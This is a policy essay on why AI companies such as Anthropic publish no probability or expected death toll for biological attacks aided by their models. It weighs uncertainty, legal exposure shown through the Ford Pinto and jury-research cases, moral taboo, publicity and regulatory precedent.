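No AI developer appears to have published the probability of a biological attack aided by its models, or the number of deaths it expects from one. At least one company, Anthropic, could probably attempt this. It says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages, and in 2025 it based its estimates of real-world uplift on a probabilistic model. It has explained why its assessments are uncertain, but not why they contain no death figure. Most explanations of the omission therefore come from outsiders or from comparisons with other industries.

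### How close companies have come

Developers give numbers for the size of a disaster more readily than for its likelihood. OpenAI refers to millions of deaths, and Anthropic cites the toll of COVID-19. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights came closest to giving a probability when they asked experts how likely individual attack plans were to cause mass casualties. Study participants wrote those plans, so the estimates do not show how often anyone would attempt an attack.

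Executives have been no more specific in public. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two or three years, but he gave no probability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, that someone could try to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Someone at the company had evidently worked through the steps of an attack, but Kaplan gave no figures.

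Employees sometimes give personal estimates of other risks. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX (Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The company warns that people could misuse AI "to design biological weapons" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*) and that its safeguards could "fail to operate as intended" (NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*). It describes its release decisions as judgement calls and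 says it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

Press coverage of the filing reports no probability or death toll for any of these events. The financial figures are more specific and include $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and up to $120.5 billion promised to SpaceX for computing power.

Companies are unlikely to publish such a probability in a securities filing. The filing's risk factors are meant to warn investors, which a broad warning does. If a company gave a figure that turned out too low, investors could use it to support a claim that the company had misled them. American law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts, but not over those made in initial public offerings. The wording of the filing is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic has estimated internally.

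### The reasons Anthropic gives

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic attributed its uncertainty about real-world risk to attackers' unknown skills, tacit knowledge and the use of proxy tasks. All three concern uplift, which is only one factor in expected deaths, and an analyst could express the resulting uncertainty as a wide range.

Anthropic does publish uncertain figures elsewhere in the same report, such as estimates of how often attackers could find a public way around its safeguards and of the cost of COVID-19. It also reasons about probability in words. The report lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, one of them redacted. For example, an attacker might buy a secret bypass method on the black market. Anthropic writes that the method would have to go only to buyers who do not reveal it to the company, and that the attacker would have to be one of those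 few buyers and accept the added risk of detection. It calls this combination unlikely.

Uncertainty could still explain why a company would find an estimate useful internally but unsuitable for publication. A rough estimate is enough for choosing which dangers to study. If one danger has a thousand times the expected harm of another, a tenfold error in either estimate does not change their order. The same error would matter a great deal if the company wanted to show that its models add fewer than 500 deaths a year. Staff who disagreed in 2025 about whether anyone could estimate the risk meaningfully might all have accepted a rough ranking. However, Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates even though they had not seen the companies' confidential test results.

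Anthropic's other stated reason is public safety, which it gives for its redactions. The redactions marked in the chapter on known weapons mostly concern protections, such as the vetting of exempt users and the monitoring of stolen access keys, and they include a whole section on safeguards. The passages on test results and on the size and likelihood of an attack have no redaction marks. Anthropic apparently did not cut a death figure from the chapter, although one could still appear in a separate internal document. Public safety is a good reason to hide the weak points in a defence, but a total number of deaths would reveal very little about them.

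### Legal exposure and the Ford Pinto

One person who replied to Greenblatt's demand for a published estimate of expected deaths could not imagine a company's legal team approving it, even if the release would clearly do more good than harm. This is an outsider's guess, and no AI developer appears to have given the same reason. It is plausible because the estimate would be written evidence that the company expected people to die. American juries can award punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, and knowing about the danger counts heavily against a company.

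The usual example is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat close behind the rear axle. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, was severely and permanently injured. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. To avoid a new trial, he accepted the trial judge's reduction of the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

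Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture at about 20 miles an hour. The California Court of Appeal recounted in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) that changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. The evidence included a 1971 internal report on the savings from deferring even minimal fixes.

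The Pinto case became notorious because of a different document, an analysis Ford prepared for federal regulators in 1973. Ford valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each and, after adding burn injuries and destroyed vehicles, put the total benefit of preventing certain fires at $49.5 million. Fitting an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles would have cost $137 million. The analysis covered rollovers of cars and light trucks, not the rear-end collisions in which the Pinto's tank failed, but the public came to remember it as the memo in which Ford priced the lives of Pinto drivers.

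The trial evidence in the Pinto case showed that Ford's managers knew about a danger and had a cheap remedy. The case therefore does not show that the jury punished Ford for writing down a number of deaths. The appeal court nevertheless said Ford had balanced human lives and limbs against profits. An AI company could be described the same way without publishing any figure. Anthropic, for example, has already written that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" and that its models would pose a very significant danger without safeguards.

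### Mock jurors and companies that weighed the cost

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, tested whether jurors punish companies for comparing the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service accounts of car accidents. In some, the company had made this comparison and decided against the improvement. Participants awarded punitive damages more often in those cases. Companies received heavier sanctions even when the analysis was sound and of the kind that government regulators use.

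Companies that placed a higher value on safety received larger penalties, because participants used the company's value as a starting point for the award. If an AI developer published an estimate of 500 expected deaths a year and valued each life at $9.1 million, the figure American transport regulators used in 2015, it could give a jury a starting point of $4.55 billion for each year of release.

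Viscusi connects this result with actual verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns from a fire in a 1979 Chevrolet, partly because the company had analysed the cost of preventing such fires. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy died when a minivan's rear door opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. In Viscusi's view, jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a child's death and ignore how unlikely the accident was beforehand. A jury could make the same comparison with a classifier, which costs a little for each question a user asks. Anthropic has written that it repeatedly changed its classifiers, partly to cut costs and partly to make them harder to defeat.

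The experiments are limited because participants read short scenarios and did not sit through a trial. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards varied with how the company presented its analysis. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he found that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than ordinary participants did. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards: Failures of a Social Science Case for Change*, the legal scholar Richard Lempert rejected the conclusions that Viscusi and a co-author drew from a related study. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the original finding was unsurprising after the uproar over Ford's eleven-dollar part.

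Courts have also reduced many of the awards that made headlines. In a later case against Ford, a California appeal court upheld $290 million in punitive damages alongside about $5 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court then sent the case back in light of its 2003 *State Farm* decision, which limited such awards. FindLaw's *A Recent California Appellate Decision* reports that the California court reversed itself. A lawyer advising an AI company today would expect it to pay less in the end than the Pinto and GM verdicts suggest, although the company would still face the trial and the publicity.

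The car cases fit the worst biological attacks poorly. A criminal would carry out the attack, so plaintiffs would have to prove that the model made a real difference. The losses could also exceed anything the company could pay. At $1 million in compensation for each death, an attack that killed a million people would create claims of $1 trillion, roughly what investors expect Anthropic to be worth. Punitive damages would make no difference if the company already could not pay the compensation, so they would matter more after an attack that killed a few hundred people.

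A lack of insurance increases this exposure. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to press reporting cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An insurer offering cover would want an estimate of expected losses to set a price, so when insurers withdraw, a company loses one of the few outside parties with a commercial reason to demand that estimate.

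Legal risk can also discourage companies from making estimates at all. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that the big American carmakers did detailed safety analyses in the 1970s and 1980s and stopped after juries and the press punished them for it. His main evidence is GM's failure to act on a faulty ignition switch linked to 13 deaths. A 315-page investigation that GM commissioned mentioned no systematic safety study, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Regulators fined GM $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the fault. The fine was less than 1% of the 1999 verdict against GM, though recalls and lawsuits added to the cost. Viscusi infers that the verdicts likely led to GM's later silence.

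If he is right, a rule requiring AI companies to publish every internal estimate might lead them to stop estimating. Anthropic has mentioned its rough estimates, which suggests that it has not stopped making them.

### The offence of counting lives

People may also object to the calculation on moral grounds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanging something people hold sacred, such as a life, for money a "taboo trade-off". In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once, so even considering the exchange counted against him.

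This applies to AI companies only by analogy. An estimate of expected deaths doesn't weigh lives against anything until the company compares it with the benefits of a release. Greenblatt asked companies for that comparison when they release a model without the safeguards their frameworks require. A company that provided it would be making a taboo trade-off in public.

A figure that defends a restriction, such as "We block this help because it would otherwise kill 500 people a year", should cause much less offence because it describes lives saved. If fear of outrage or lawsuits were the only obstacle, one might expect companies to publish such figures, but none appears to have done so.

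One possible reason is that readers could use a published figure for lives saved to work out how many deaths the company still accepts. If a block stops 95% of the harm and saves 500 lives a year, about 26 expected deaths a year remain. Readers could also estimate the expected harm from any period when the block was not working, such as the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its contractor platforms.

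### Publicity and the company as its own judge

The reply to Greenblatt that raised the concern about attracting attackers also said that someone with no wish to do harm might try the task just to see whether it worked, and that knowing which tasks a model helps with could make an attack easier.

Companies have already taken most of that risk. Anthropic's chief scientist has spoken in a news magazine about synthesizing a virus like COVID, the company's filing lists biological weapons among the misuses of AI, and in September 2026 the company said it had blocked accounts whose activity could support the development of such weapons. Attackers can already learn from these statements whether the companies consider their models useful. A headline such as "AI firm expects 500 deaths" would attract more attention than "very low but not negligible", so the concern has some merit, but it applies mainly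 to how a company announces a figure.

Critics also point out that each company assesses its own risk. TIME notes that Anthropic alone judges whether it has kept to its policy and faces no outside penalty for breaking it, beyond damage to its reputation. Greenblatt thought Anthropic had handled its biological tests better than its competitors had, but wrote that the public information was consistent with the company having chosen thresholds to get the result it wanted.

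A company that wanted to look safe could publish a very low estimate, as Fouchier did for his bird flu experiments, so a conflict of interest does not by itself explain the absence of numbers. But critics attacked his figure, and an AI company might expect the same. A verbal rating is harder to prove wrong, so it suits a company that wants to reassure people and avoid an argument about the inputs to an estimate.

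### Regulators that publish such figures

Government agencies routinely state how many deaths they expect a rule to prevent and the dollar value of preventing each one. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is estimated mainly from the extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs. If workers accept an extra $910 a year for an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death.

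American agencies did not always accept putting a dollar value on lives. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes a 1982 dispute over a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration considered lives too sacred to value and counted only lost earnings and medical costs. By that count, the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute. He valued each life at $3 million, roughly ten times the agency's figure. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

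Public anger still limits how agencies can value lives. The Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing the lives of people over 65 at 37% less in an air pollution analysis, but dropped the idea after an outcry over the "senior discount." Viscusi considers the wider controversy about valuing lives largely over.

Several other regulated industries have produced figures for deaths, under conditions that AI developers do not share.

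| Risk | Published figure | What the figure rests on | What protects the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles (US) | $9.1 million per expected death prevented | Wage data and counted crash deaths | The White House requires cost and benefit estimates for every major rule |
| Federal dams (US) | A guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year per dam, above which the case for repairs grows stronger | Engineering models and past dam failures | Federal law bars most claims against the government for flood damage |
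| Nuclear power (US) | Up to 3,400 deaths in the worst accident, in a 1957 government study | Physical models of a radiation release | The government wrote the study, and Congress limited the industry's liability that year |
| Medicines (US) | Death rates of about 4.5% with antipsychotic drugs and 2.6% with a placebo, among elderly patients with dementia | Controlled trials | The regulator requires the warning, which also helps the maker defend itself in court |

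Most of these publishers are governments, which have no shareholders and little to fear from a jury. Some of them also had decades of recorded accidents to work from. Even so, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, withheld a mid-1960s update of its accident study, which had much worse figures, until 1973.

Drug companies are the closest comparison, because they are private firms that print a death rate on their own product. They can count deaths in a trial, and the patient who takes the drug benefits from it as well as bearing its risk. All makers of drugs in the same class must carry the same warning, so no company looks more dangerous than its competitors for disclosing the risk. An AI developer has no trial that could count deaths from attacks, and the people at risk include many who never use its models.

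No one yet requires AI companies to publish fatality figures, and the California and New York laws leave probability out of their definitions of catastrophic risk. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to test for biological and other catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency that can act on the results. Such an agency could prescribe the form of an estimate for all developers. Viscusi has proposed a legal safe harbour for companies that analyse product risks responsibly. A version for AI could stop plaintiffs from using the existence of an estimate as evidence of recklessness, while leaving companies liable for bad decisions.

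### Which explanations fit private estimates

The table shows who offers each explanation and whether it would account for a company that makes an estimate but keeps it private.

| Explanation | Who offers it | Fit with a private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about attackers, skills and tests | Anthropic, as a reason for doubting what its tests show | Partial: an estimate may be good enough to rank dangers and too rough to defend in public |
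| Public safety | Anthropic, as a reason for its redactions | Good for a step-by-step breakdown, poor for a total |
| Legal exposure | An outsider's guess, supported by analogy with carmakers | Good, but with no direct evidence from an AI company |
| Moral outrage | Analogy with psychology experiments and public agencies | Good for deaths a company accepts, weaker for deaths it prevents |
| Publicity that prompts attacks | An outsider | Weak, since companies already describe the danger openly |
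| Conflict of interest | Outsiders | Partial: it explains a preference for vague ratings, but a company could also publish a flattering figure |
| No requirement, and no competitor that does it | An inference from the laws and company frameworks | Good |

Legal exposure and the lack of any requirement to publish best explain the missing figures, and they reinforce each other. If one of five similar developers published an estimate of 120 added deaths a year and the other four published nothing, the public and the courts would probably treat that company as the dangerous one. Uncertainty probably explains why any internal estimates are rough, but companies publish rough estimates of things other than deaths.

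All of this assumes that a private estimate for biology exists. Anthropic says it makes rough estimates for some dangers but does not say which, and the other developers have disclosed less. If nobody has made an estimate for biology, uncertainty or a lack of demand would be enough to explain why none has been published.

The confidential reports that signatories of the EU's code of practice send to the AI Office could help distinguish between these explanations. If the reports contain yearly probabilities and death tolls, uncertainty is not what keeps companies from publishing the figures. If they describe the risk only in words, the companies either distrust the numbers or have never calculated them. A legal safe harbour would be a similar test, because companies that feared lawsuits should start to publish once the law protected them.

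Internal records would be more direct evidence. The court in the Pinto case learned from company reports and from Copp, a former employee, what Ford's managers knew. A lawsuit or a former employee could similarly reveal whether an AI company had estimated deaths from biological misuse, and whether scientists or lawyers decided to keep the result private. A less adversarial option is for an outside reviewer to report whether an estimate exists without disclosing the number. Anthropic already shows some unpublished material to reviewers such as METR.
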